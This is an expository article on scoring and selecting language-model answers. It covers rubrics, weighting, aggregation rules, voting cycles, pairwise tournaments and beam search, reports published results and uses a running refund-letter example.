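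Tkachenko and colleagues got 59.8% with rubrics written by GPT-5.1, counting only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10. They recommend that experts always review automatically written rubrics. Both studies used models much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may write better criteria.

### Learning criteria from human preferences

Sun and colleagues nearly closed the gap on RubricBench, but needed preference data to do it. They started from about 36,600 prompts in HelpSteer3, a public data set with a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt. They had a model compare the two answers and propose criteria that would distinguish them. Asking instead what makes a good answer tends to yield generalities such as clarity and completeness.

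After merging duplicates, the researchers had a bank of about 1,000 criteria. They trained a small network to pick the relevant ones for a prompt, and learned an importance weight for each criterion. To compare answers $a$ and $b$ to prompt $x$, the system computes

$$F(x,a,b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x,a,b)$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ to the prompt and $w_i$ is its importance. The scorer supplies $z_i$, which is 1 if only $a$ passes, −1 if only $b$ passes and 0 if they do equally well, with a further 0.25 towards whichever answer the scorer prefers on that criterion. A positive total means that $a$ wins.

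Training ran for three rounds. After each of the first two, the researchers collected the pairs the system got wrong or barely got right, had a model write tempting but inferior answers to the same prompts, and derived new criteria from them. For a new prompt, the finished system uses six criteria from the bank.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the scorer, accuracy on RubricBench was 59.0% with self-written rubrics, 82.8% with the learned criteria and 83.1% with human rubrics. With four other scorers, the learned criteria gave 77% to 82% accuracy.

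The learned weights seem to matter more than the wording of the criteria. Giving the six chosen criteria equal weight lowered accuracy to 64.3%, while building the bank of criteria by asking what makes a good answer, but keeping the trained weights, lowered it only to 73.5%. Copying the criteria into an ordinary prompt would therefore probably lose most of the gain.

RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, the source of the training data. The researchers removed training examples that shared 13-word sequences with the test, but the system may still have learned preferences particular to that source. The system also remained weaker on safety, where it scored 83.8%, compared with 92.5% when human rubrics were used.

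The learned and human rubrics had similar totals but led to different verdicts on 27% of the pairs. In one pair, the user asked for a polished version of a graduate-school self-introduction. The learned criteria favoured a tidy list of suggestions over the rewritten text, because none of them required the answer to do the task.

This system is a trained reward model in the narrow sense, even though its criteria are readable, because its weights and its choice of criteria come from fitting human preferences.

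### Choices in a scoring call

Whoever writes the scorer's instruction has to choose the form of the verdict, whether the scorer explains it, and how many criteria to include in each call.

A yes/no verdict is simple, but it treats a letter that mentions store credit in passing the same as one that explains how to apply. A 0 to 10 rating can separate them if the scorer uses the numbers consistently. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found the closest agreement between people and models on a scale of 0 to 5. Consistency depended on the task. On a reliability measure where 1 is perfect, panels of models and panels of people both reached about 0.97 when judging whether sentences had similar meanings. When judging the quality of summaries, the models reached 0.57 and the people 0.93.

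The order of the explanation and the verdict matters because each token the scorer generates depends on the ones before it. Explaining first lets the scorer work through the evidence, but a mistake in the explanation can carry over into the verdict. An explanation written afterwards can't affect the verdict, though it may help someone check the grading.

Grading eight letters on six criteria takes 48 calls if each criterion gets its own call, and eight if each call covers the whole rubric. The usual reason for separate calls is to avoid the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects the ratings of others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main experiments for this reason. Models may be no more prone to the halo effect than people. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), none of the 12 models grading essays showed a stronger halo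 effect than the more affected human rater on the same essays. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, "rubric interference", in which the verdict on one criterion changes when the other criteria in the call change, even though the answer stays the same.

### Turning verdicts into a score

The next step is to combine the verdicts. Tkachenko and colleagues use the same formula as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*:

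$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if answer $y$ satisfies criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. The numerator is the sum of the weights of all satisfied criteria, and the denominator is the sum of only the positive weights. A criterion with a negative weight describes something undesirable, so satisfying it lowers the score.

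Applied to the three refund letters from the first section, a yes/no rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the shop accepts returns for 30 days | 5 | yes | no | yes |
| Names something the customer can still do | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Acknowledges the customer's disappointment | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Refuses without a greeting, an apology or thanks | −4 | yes | no | no |
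| **Score** | | **0.4** | **0.5** | **0.7** |

The positive weights sum to 10, and reply A earns 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 points, so its score is 0.4. Without the negative criterion, A would score 0.8 and win, but with it the shop sends C. The last two criteria overlap, so A loses points for bluntness twice, which the shop may not intend.

An answer that satisfies every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1, and a very bad answer can score below 0. The denominator is the same for every candidate answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. Dividing by it puts scores for different prompts on a common scale, which is useful when the scores serve as training rewards. For ratings from 0 to 10, one can replace $z_k$ with the rating divided by 10.

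Negative criteria can confuse a scorer, because a "yes" means the answer has a fault. Zhang, Li and colleagues address this with worked examples in their instruction. In one, a concise answer doesn't meet the criterion "Is overly verbose", so the correct verdict is false.

### A comparison of scoring formats

In September 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared these formats on medical and scientific questions. In their standard call, the scorer judges one criterion by writing an explanation and then a yes/no verdict. They changed one feature of this call at a time. Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, generated the answers. Another small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the larger GPT-OSS-20B scored them. The two generators, two scorers and two subjects made eight settings.

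To measure accuracy, the researchers had three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, grade the same answers. For each answer and criterion, they treated the majority verdict as correct (the gold label), or the average if the models gave ratings. If all three models made the same mistake, it became the gold label.

The researchers also tested how useful each format was by using it to train generators. Each generator wrote eight answers per question, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights using the scorer's totals as rewards. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained generators on four test sets: HealthBench, ResearchQA, and held-out questions from the medical and scientific training collections. Each generator was tested on the two sets for its subject, which gives 16 comparisons per format.

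| Change to the standard call | Accuracy of verdicts | Generator's results after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | Higher in 3 of 4 settings with the small scorer, lower in all 4 with GPT-OSS-20B | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Verdict before explanation | Best of the three options in 5 of 8 settings | Best of the three options in 12 of 16 comparisons |
| All criteria in one call | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Better in 6 of 16 comparisons |

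Ratings reduced the share of tied answers in all eight settings, which also matters for selection. They were also more stable across repeated calls and when the researchers made the instruction stricter or more lenient. However, both measures give ratings partial credit. A rating of 7 counts as 90% correct when the gold label is 8, so a scorer that always answered 5 would be perfectly stable and at least 50% accurate. The training gains from ratings were small, with no average differing from its yes/no counterpart by more than 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

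The third option was to leave explanations out. This gave the most repeatable verdicts, but putting the verdict before the explanation did best overall. The researchers suggest that a weak scorer's faulty explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict, which fits the larger training benefit they saw with the small scorer. Putting the verdict first also made scorers say yes more often, so they recognised more of the criteria that an answer met but overlooked more of those it failed. The order may well matter less for models that reason at length before writing any output.

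Putting all the criteria in one call hurt the small scorer most. It became more lenient, especially towards criteria early or in the middle of the list. On science questions, the share of tied pairs rose from 33% to 57% for one generator and from 26% to 64% for the other. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less, so a team with a capable scorer might reasonably accept the small loss of accuracy to make far fewer calls.

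These results don't directly show which format picks the best candidate. The training results measure how well a generator learns from the scores of all eight answers, whereas selection depends on identifying the best one. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a best-of-n experiment, but its scorers gave each answer a single overall mark from 0 to 100 instead of grading the criteria separately. The accuracy column is more relevant to selection because it was measured on fixed answers, without training.

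### Scorers that write their own principles

Some scorers write new criteria each time they grade. Liu, Wang and colleagues built one at DeepSeek from Google's Gemma-2-27B (*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, 2025). In a single call, it reads the prompt and all the candidates, writes one set of principles to suit them, criticises each candidate against those principles, and gives each a score from 1 to 10.

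The system repeats this up to 32 times, shuffling the candidates each time, and adds up the scores:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is the score of candidate $i$ in run $j$, and $k$ is the number of runs. Each run can produce different principles, so one odd set has limited influence. The sum is also finer than a single score: with 32 runs, totals range from 32 to 320, which makes ties less likely.

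Simply telling a model to write its own principles first usually made little difference. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by less than half a point on each of two tests, while Gemma-2-27B gained five points on one and nothing on the other. Both models did better when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to the right choice, but this filter required knowing that choice already.

They therefore fine-tuned the scorer on examples of its own grading, discarding runs that disagreed with the known preference and cases that were too easy. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 when it gave its highest score to the preferred answer and −1 when it didn't. They also trained a second model to predict which grading runs were correct, so that the system could add up scores from only the half rated most likely to be correct.

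Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 67.9% with one run to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. Using the second model as well raised the 32-run result to 72.8%. A standard judge built on the same base model gained only 0.6 points from eight runs, so repeated grading alone may not improve an ordinary prompted scorer much.

Scorers of this kind are trained reward models, because their developers adjusted their weights to reproduce known preferences, though they return written reasons along with a number, as prompted scorers do. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained another such system in *OpenRubrics*. They showed a model preferred and rejected answers and had it write rubrics containing "hard rules" that the prompt states outright, such as a word limit, and broader "principles", such as sound reasoning. They kept only the rubrics that led the model to the preferred answer, and used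 them to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write rubrics and the other to judge. Across the benchmarks, the trained pair averaged 70.1%, while the original Qwen3-8B, prompted to do both jobs, averaged 57.7%.

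## Combining several scores into one choice

Once a scorer has graded every candidate on every criterion, some rule has to turn the grades into one choice. In the refund example from the first section, letter A got 10 for accuracy, 9 for helpfulness and 3 for tone. Letter B got 7 for each, and letter C got 8, 4 and 9. Each letter wins under one of these rules:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
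| Add the grades | 22 | 21 | 21 | A |
| Compare the lowest grades | 3 | 7 | 4 | B |
| Require at least 5 for tone, then compare accuracy | out | 7 | 8 | C |

### What each rule assumes

Adding an answer's scores together lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another, point for point. Britain's Government Analysis Function calls such methods compensatory in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*.

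Weights change how much a point on one criterion counts relative to a point on another. If helpfulness and tone count double, the totals become 34, 35 and 34, and B wins. Some balanced candidates can't win under any weights, though. Suppose three letters score (9, 3), (3, 9) and (5, 5) on two criteria. Whatever the weights, the third letter's weighted average is 5 and at least one of the others averages 6 or more, so a weighted sum never picks the third.

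The highest-minimum rule would pick that third letter, because under this rule no strength can make up for a weakness. It would also pick B over a letter graded 10, 10 and 6, a choice few shops would want. A single mistaken low grade can eliminate a good candidate, and a longer rubric gives the scorer more chances to make that mistake. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule while the model is still writing, with up to ten objectives, and reports better worst-case scores than other methods of this type.

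With a threshold, the shop would rule out letters whose tone scores too low and pick the most accurate of the rest. LaMDA's safety cut-off worked this way. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) defends the approach by arguing that extra harmlessness is of little use beyond some point, and tests where that point lies. A small model wrote 20 answers to each prompt from a safety data set, a trained reward model scored them from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged which were harmless. It judged more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so −12 was a reasonable cut-off. The shop could set its own cut-off by having someone read letters at each tone grade and mark the acceptable ones. It would also need a fallback for when no letter passes, such as generating more.

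*Pareto filtering* requires the fewest assumptions about trade-offs. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and the filter drops every dominated candidate. It would drop a fourth letter graded 7, 6 and 7, because B dominates it. It keeps A, B and C, since each letter beats each of the others on at least one criterion. The filter tends to drop fewer candidates as the number of criteria grows. If grades were independent and never tied, one given candidate would dominate another with probability 1/8 on three criteria and 1/64 on six.

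These rules can work together. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, also from the British government, recommends first dropping options that fail a critical requirement, then checking for a clear favourite, and weighing trade-offs only if there is none. For the shop, a minimum of 5 for tone removes A. Neither B nor C dominates the other, and both total 21 with equal weights, so the shop must still decide whether C's extra accuracy and warmth are worth its lack of next steps.

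### Equal weights, unequal influence

Adding scores gives more weight to criteria with larger scales. If the scorer graded tone out of 100 and everything else out of 10, the totals would be 49, 84 and 102, and C would win although nobody had decided that tone matters most. A similar problem is harder to notice when all criteria share a scale. If the scorer gives every letter 7 or 8 for accuracy but uses the whole range for tone, tone will decide most choices.

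Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured this effect using scores from the model Mistral-7B. Their score $D_k$ for criterion $k$ is the logarithm of how much more probable the scorer finds "Yes" than "No" when asked whether an answer meets the criterion. They define the criterion's *reward gain* as

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{criterion met}] - \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{criterion not met}]$$

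If the criterion has weight $w_k$, meeting it raises the total by $w_k \Delta_k$ on average. The gains averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal weights had quite unequal influence.

Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, and the rankings got worse, even though they used the true labels, which a real system wouldn't have. The share of candidate groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one data set and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. A small gain means that the scorer hardly distinguishes answers that meet the criterion from answers that don't, and dividing by that gain magnifies the noise in its scores.

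Dividing each criterion's grades by their standard deviation, a common way to put them on one scale, carries a similar risk. Suppose seven of eight letters get 8 for accuracy and one gets 9 by accident. After the division, that extra point is worth about three standard deviations.

Fan and colleagues had more success with clipping. Their method estimates a typical low and a typical high score from the current candidates and sets any score outside that range to the nearer of the two, which limits how much any one criterion can separate two candidates. It ranked candidates better than every other method they compared. They define the correct ranking by how many criteria each answer truly meets, so the result shows how well the method follows the rubric but not whether people would prefer the answers it chooses.

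### Criteria that overlap

Suppose the shop's rubric lists both "tone" and "warmth", and the scorer gives each letter the same grade for both. The totals become 25, 28 and 30, and C wins because its best quality counts twice. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare this to a doctor with two blood tests that both signal inflammation, who shouldn't treat them as independent evidence. They set the weights by

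$$\mathbf{w} = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores, which records how strongly they vary together, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. If all criteria vary equally and two of them have correlation $r$ with each other but none with the rest, each of the two gets weight $1/\sqrt{1+r}$, while an independent criterion gets 1. At a correlation of 0.9, the pair counts for 1.45 criteria instead of 2. The formula therefore reduces double counting without removing it, and it needs no preference data.

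Scoring with GPT-4o on Shen and colleagues' rubrics identified the better answer in 70.0% of 350 hard pairs with equal weights, 72.4% with weights assigned by a model, and 73.3% with the covariance weights. The difference between the last two is about three pairs. On 10,200 pairs labelled by people, the figures were 71.2%, 72.6% and 73.7%.

Other evidence on weighting is mixed. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and added the same covariance weighting to a rubric that already had model-assigned importance scores from 1 to 5. Accuracy rose by 0.27 points with one scorer and didn't improve with another. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a model compares the criteria two at a time to decide which matters more, and the resulting weights improved accuracy by up to 5.79% over equal weights. Ten criteria require 45 comparisons, but the same weights then apply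 to every candidate. Replacing equal weights probably helps more than refining weights that are already sensible.

Some overlap between criteria may be worth keeping. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes criteria from several roles. The system deletes only exact duplicates, because criteria that are similar across several roles may be important.

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) criticises equal weights for another reason: a scorer can check format or length almost with certainty but judges tone much less reliably. But if the shop weighted its criteria by reliability alone, the format of its letters could easily count for more than their kindness.

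### Letting the criteria vote

Voting avoids the problem of scales. For any two candidates, each criterion counts as one vote for the candidate with the higher grade, and the candidate with more votes wins. Letter A beats both B and C on accuracy and helpfulness. C's six-point lead over A on tone counts as only one vote, so the shop again sends A, the rude letter.

Votes can also go round in a circle, as with these three candidates:

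| Candidate | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X beats Y on accuracy and tone, Y beats Z on accuracy and helpfulness, and Z beats X on helpfulness and tone, so each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other. In a knockout tournament, the winner is whoever sits out the first match. For example, if X and Y meet first, X wins and then loses to Z. Adding the scores doesn't produce a winner either, because each candidate totals 6.

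The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1950. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply Arrow's theorem to criteria. With two or more criteria and at least three options, no method of merging rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of rankings and always produces a consistent overall ranking.
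- If every criterion ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single criterion always decides the result.
- The order of two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

Majority voting breaks the first condition when it produces a cycle. Averaging each option's rank across criteria avoids cycles but breaks the last condition. Gordienko and colleagues found a real case of this when they ranked language models by accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5, but adding an older Llama model to the list reversed their order. The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum of grades, because the sum uses the size of the differences as well as the order, but the grades must be on comparable scales.

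Gordienko and colleagues also looked for voting cycles among 23 language models and found at least one in 51 of 57 subjects. They searched many combinations of models and measures, so this result shows that cycles are easy to find, but not how often one would affect a choice among eight candidates. Cycles are impossible if the candidates can be put in a single order, such as shortest to longest, where each criterion's scores peak at one point and fall steadily on either side of it.

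A system can check for cycles by looking only at groups of three candidates, because *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that any larger cycle contains a three-way one. Eight candidates form 56 such groups.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that even on a single question, language models used as scorers sometimes prefer a first answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A major cause of these cycles is *position bias*, where the verdict depends on which answer comes first in the prompt. Asking about each pair in both orders reduced the cycles, and with stronger scorers it reduced them more than choosing the order at random.

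### Counting approvals

The simplest published way to vote on criteria doesn't compare candidates with each other. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, call it BoN-MAV, short for best-of-n with multi-agent verification. It uses several *aspect scorers*, each of which is a model with a prompt that names one aspect to check and a way of checking it. One might be GPT-4o-mini going through a solution step by step for mathematical errors. The procedure has three steps:

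1. Sample $n$ candidates from the generator.
2. Show each candidate separately to each of $m$ aspect scorers, which answer True or False.
3. Return the candidate with the most Trues.

Lifshitz and colleagues chose yes/no answers because scores from different models may be on different scales, while every approval counts the same. However, this makes the totals coarse. Five scorers allow only six totals, from 0 to 5, so at least two of eight candidates must tie.

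An approval may also mean only that the scorer's criterion did not apply. In one example, five scorers evaluated an incorrect mathematics solution. The one checking unit conversions approved it because the problem contained no units. Another missed the error after a quick look, and the other three caught it.

The researchers built 20 aspect scorers from Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, then used validation questions with known answers to choose a subset for each subject. They tested eight generators on mathematics, general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming, with 16 candidates per question. Choosing the candidate with the most approvals beat majority voting in 25 of the 32 combinations of generator and subject, tied in one and lost in six. It never beat majority voting for GPT-4o, the best generator in the study.

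In seven of eight comparisons by Lifshitz and colleagues, a set of different scorers did better than the same number of calls to the best scorer in that set. When few calls were available, though, choosing by approvals did worse than both majority voting and a reward model, because the checks used calls that could have produced more candidates.

### Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments

Guan and Du start from the idea that comparing is often easier than grading. An optometrist doesn't ask patients for their prescription, but shows them two lenses and asks which is clearer. Their method, Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments, keeps the aspect scorers and has them choose between two candidates at a time:

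1. *Generate.* Sample $n$ candidates.
2. *Pair.* Place them in a knockout bracket. If $n$ isn't a power of two, the last candidate skips the first round.
3. *Compare.* In each match, every aspect scorer reads both candidates and names the better one on its aspect, or states no preference. It does this twice, with the candidates in opposite orders. If both verdicts favour the same candidate, that candidate gets the vote. If the verdicts conflict, the software awards the vote at random.
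4. *Advance.* The candidate with more votes goes through. Abstentions count for neither side, so a single vote can decide a match. If the votes are equal, or every scorer abstains, the software picks at random.
5. *Repeat.* Continue until one candidate is left, and return it.

Comparing the answers in a second order is meant to counter position bias, which was considerable for some models. When GPT-5-mini compared answers by GPT-5.2, it chose the one shown first only 32% to 36% of the time, depending on the task.

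Every match eliminates one candidate, so choosing a winner from $n$ candidates takes $n-1$ matches. Scoring each match on $m$ aspects in both orders takes $2m(n-1)$ calls. For eight candidates and five aspects, that is $2 \times 5 \times 7 = 70$ calls, compared with $5 \times 8 = 40$ for counting approvals. Each comparison also contains two solutions, so the scorers read up to about four times as much text. The tournament is also slower, because its three rounds must run one after another, while all 40 approval calls can run at once.

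### What the tournament study found

Guan and Du tested the method on five tasks. Two were sets of math problems, 150 from AIME and 93 from HMMT. The third was a set of 300 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic fields. The other two were chess tasks with 300 problems each. In "chess validity", the model completes the last move of a game by naming a legal square. In "chess optimality", it suggests a move for White, and the chess program Stockfish evaluates the resulting position in pawns.

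Separate models generated and scored the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5-mini compared those of GPT-5.2, so both scorers were smaller models from the same family as the generator. GPT-5-mini also compared the answers of the small open model Qwen3-8B. In this pairing, the scorer was much better at math than the generator. With majority voting, GPT-5-mini solved 53% of the AIME problems, while Qwen3-8B solved 21%.

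Each method chose among eight candidates. The chess optimality column is in pawns, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Generator | Selection method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Chess validity | Chess optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Majority vote | 96.7 | 50.5 | 48.0 | **99.0** | 0.03 |
| | Reward model | 97.3 | 50.5 | 43.3 | 98.0 | 0.11 |
| | Approvals | 96.7 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 97.3 | 0.06 |
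| | Tournament | **98.0** | **54.8** | **49.7** | 98.7 | **0.17** |
| GPT-5.2 | Majority vote | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 | 1.87 |
| | Reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 | 1.67 |
| | Approvals | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 | 1.86 |
| | Tournament | **82.7** | **39.8** | **15.0** | **70.0** | **1.98** |
| Qwen3-8B | Majority vote | 21.3 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 0.59 |
| | Reward model | 24.0 | 6.5 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 0.58 |
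| | Approvals | 28.7 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 0.68 |
| | Tournament | **31.3** | **10.8** | **14.3** | **15.7** | **1.22** |

The tournament did best in 14 of the 15 pairings of generator and task, and lost the other by one problem in 300. Some of its wins were just as narrow, such as a one-problem lead with Gemini on AIME. The researchers tested its lead over approvals for the two larger generators and found it unlikely to be due to chance in seven of ten cases. They didn't run that test for Qwen3-8B, whose gain in chess optimality should be treated with caution because a forced mate counts as 100 pawns, so a single position can shift the average by a third of a pawn.

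Guan and Du tested whether comparison and aspects each helped by removing them in turn. The approvals rows use the same aspects and scorers without comparison, and the tournament beat them in all 15 pairings. To remove the aspects, Guan and Du kept the tournament but asked only which solution was better. GPT-5.2's accuracy on AIME fell from 82.7% to 66.7% with one such question per match, and to 69.3% with five. The full method did better in all ten tests without aspects, which covered the two larger generators.

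The aspects seem to matter more than the comparison. GPT-5.2 scored 78.0% on AIME with the aspects but no comparison, and approvals on named aspects beat five generic comparisons in nine of the ten cases. Part of this advantage may come from varied instructions rather than the aspects themselves, since two of the five AIME scorers check general correctness, one by summarising the solutions and the other by looking for mistakes.

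The random draw of the bracket had a modest effect. Across five draws, GPT-5.2's accuracy on HMMT ranged from 36.6% to 40.9%, and the worst bracket did no better than approvals. Guan and Du also checked for cycles and found that each single-aspect scorer gave consistent preferences in 89% to 98% of three-way groups. The combined vote can still cycle when every criterion is perfectly consistent, as it does with X, Y and Z.

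Other formats depend less on the bracket but need more calls. This table shows GPT-5.2's results on chess validity, where at least one of the eight candidates was correct for 80% of the problems. The call counts assume five aspects and both orders.

| Format | Matches | Scoring calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | none | 40 | 62.0% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70 | 70.0% |
| Swiss (three rounds, pairing candidates with similar records) | 12 | 120 | 70.3% |
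| Double elimination (out after two losses) | 14 or 15 | 140 or 150 | 72.3% |
| Every pair, most wins | 28 | 280 | 75.7% |

Guan and Du prefer the knockout because it gets most of the gain with the fewest calls. Where errors have serious consequences, a further 5.7 points could well justify four times as many calls, though the result comes from one generator on one task.

### Steering the choice with weights

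Guan and Du's conciseness test, which the first section introduced, works by giving one aspect more votes. They added a sixth scorer with weight $w$ and left the other five at 1, so a candidate's total in a match became

$$c_i = \sum_v w_v \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{scorer } v \text{ prefers candidate } i]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the scorer prefers that candidate and 0 otherwise.

At $w = 3$, the new scorer has three of the eight votes. If no scorer abstains, the more concise solution wins when at least two of the other five scorers vote for it, ties when one does, and loses five votes to three when none do. Accuracy hardly fell because a shorter solution can't win when every other scorer votes against it.

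On HMMT, the selected solutions became 8% shorter for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14% shorter for GPT-5.2. These reductions were somewhat smaller than on AIME. Across both competitions, the extra weight closed 36% to 79% of the gap in length between the usual choice and the shortest candidate.

Aggressiveness was the aspect added to chess optimality. Software counted how often the selected move was a check or a capture, so the measurement didn't rely on a language model's opinion. At $w = 3$, the number of such moves rose by 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42% for GPT-5.2. The shop could similarly steer its letters by adding a scorer for warmth and raising its weight until staff liked the selected letters.

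### Fitting the weights to preferences

One can collect rankings of answers and calculate the weights that best reproduce them, instead of adjusting weights by hand. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Constitutions to Control*. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document on how its models should behave, into 329 criteria. They used 89 of these because many rarely made a difference in their experiments.

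An open model, such as Gemma 3 12B, graded several candidates for each prompt on the 89 criteria. The same model then read the constitution and picked the candidate that fitted it best, then the best of the rest, and so on until it had ranked them all. Each candidate $y$ has a total $r(y) = \sum_k \beta_k \phi_k(y)$, where $\phi_k(y)$ is its grade on criterion $k$ and $\beta_k$ is the weight to find. The Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of rankings, assumes that at each step

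$$P(y \text{ is picked}) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

with the sum running over the candidates still left. For three candidates with totals of 2, 1 and 0, the first pick goes to the top candidate with probability 0.67 and the second pick to the middle one with probability 0.73, so the chance of this exact ranking is 0.49. Fitting means searching for the weights that make the observed rankings as probable as possible, here about 800 rankings for each model. With only two candidates, the formula is the one that engineers use to train reward models on pairs of answers.

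The fitted weights showed which criteria went with a higher ranking. For Gemma, the weight on sycophancy (changing a judgement to please the user) was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. The researchers could see the mistake and reverse it. They also tried a version that fixes in advance which criteria may raise the total score and which may lower it.

Gaebler and colleagues applied each set of weights by selecting the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt from a fixed pool, which is ordinary best-of-n. In some settings, one concern had an "infinite" weight, so the system kept only the candidates that scored best on it, then used the other weights to choose among them. They then fine-tuned models on the selected answers, so their results describe the trained models and not selection alone. Raising the weight on helpfulness made those models more helpful, but also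 more likely to assist with harmful requests.

Like Sun and colleagues' learned criteria, this fitted rubric is a trained reward model in the narrow sense, even though a language model supplied the preferences. A shop doesn't train a model when it sets the weights by hand or asks a language model which criteria matter most. But if it uses software to adjust the weights until the total scores reproduce the ranking of a set of letters, it is training a small reward model on top of a prompted scorer, and it should test the result on letters it didn't use for fitting.

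Such a model can learn only from its criteria, which is sometimes an advantage. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels for job recommendations so that the labels increasingly favoured gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models trained with them. The fitted rubric changed little, because it had a criterion for whether men and women were treated differently but none for which of them a recommendation favoured.

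## Scoring and keeping partial answers

The methods so far score each answer after the generator finishes it. A system can also score answers while the generator is still writing them, drop the weak ones and continue only the strong ones. This saves the most computation when answers are long. In *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that generating 512 solutions to a single AIME problem takes several hours on one top-end Nvidia chip, even with the small model Qwen3-8B.

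### Beam search with tokens and with steps

Ordinary *beam search* works on tokens. A model that always takes the most probable next token can miss the most probable text. In the refund letter that begins "Unfortunately, your", the word "request" had a probability of 0.5 and "order" 0.2. Suppose the most likely word after "request" has a probability of 0.3, and the most likely word after "order" has 0.9. The two continuations have probabilities of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the one that starts with "order" is more probable. Beam search can find it by keeping several of the most probable partial texts after every token. The number it keeps is the *beam width*.

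Probable text isn't always good text, and *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes newer work that guides the search with an outside evaluator instead. These versions usually work in steps, such as a sentence, an equation or a paragraph. With $N$ continuations per step and $B$ partial answers kept, the procedure is:

1. *Expand.* Have the generator write $N$ continuations, each one step long, shared evenly among the partial answers it has kept. At the start there is only an empty answer.
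2. *Score.* Have the scorer grade each of the resulting partial answers.
3. *Prune.* Set finished answers aside, keep the $B$ best unfinished ones and drop the rest.
4. *Repeat* until no unfinished answers remain or the search reaches a step limit.
5. *Return.* Score the finished answers as in best-of-n and return the best.

*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) points out that the procedure becomes best-of-n if one step is long enough to hold a whole answer.

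With $N = 8$ and ten-step answers, the generator writes about as much text as it would for eight complete candidates. But the scorer makes about 80 calls instead of eight, and the steps must run one after another.

Pruning can also throw away the best answer. In an invented example, the shop's system writes four opening sentences for the refund letter, keeps two, and then completes those two letters.

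| Opening | Score for opening | Kept | Score of the best letter it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for writing, and I'm sorry the item wasn't right." | 8 | yes | 7 |
| "I understand how disappointing this must be." | 7 | yes | 6 |
| "You bought this 41 days ago, and we accept returns for 30 days." | 5 | no | 9 |
| "Your request is refused." | 2 | no | 4 |

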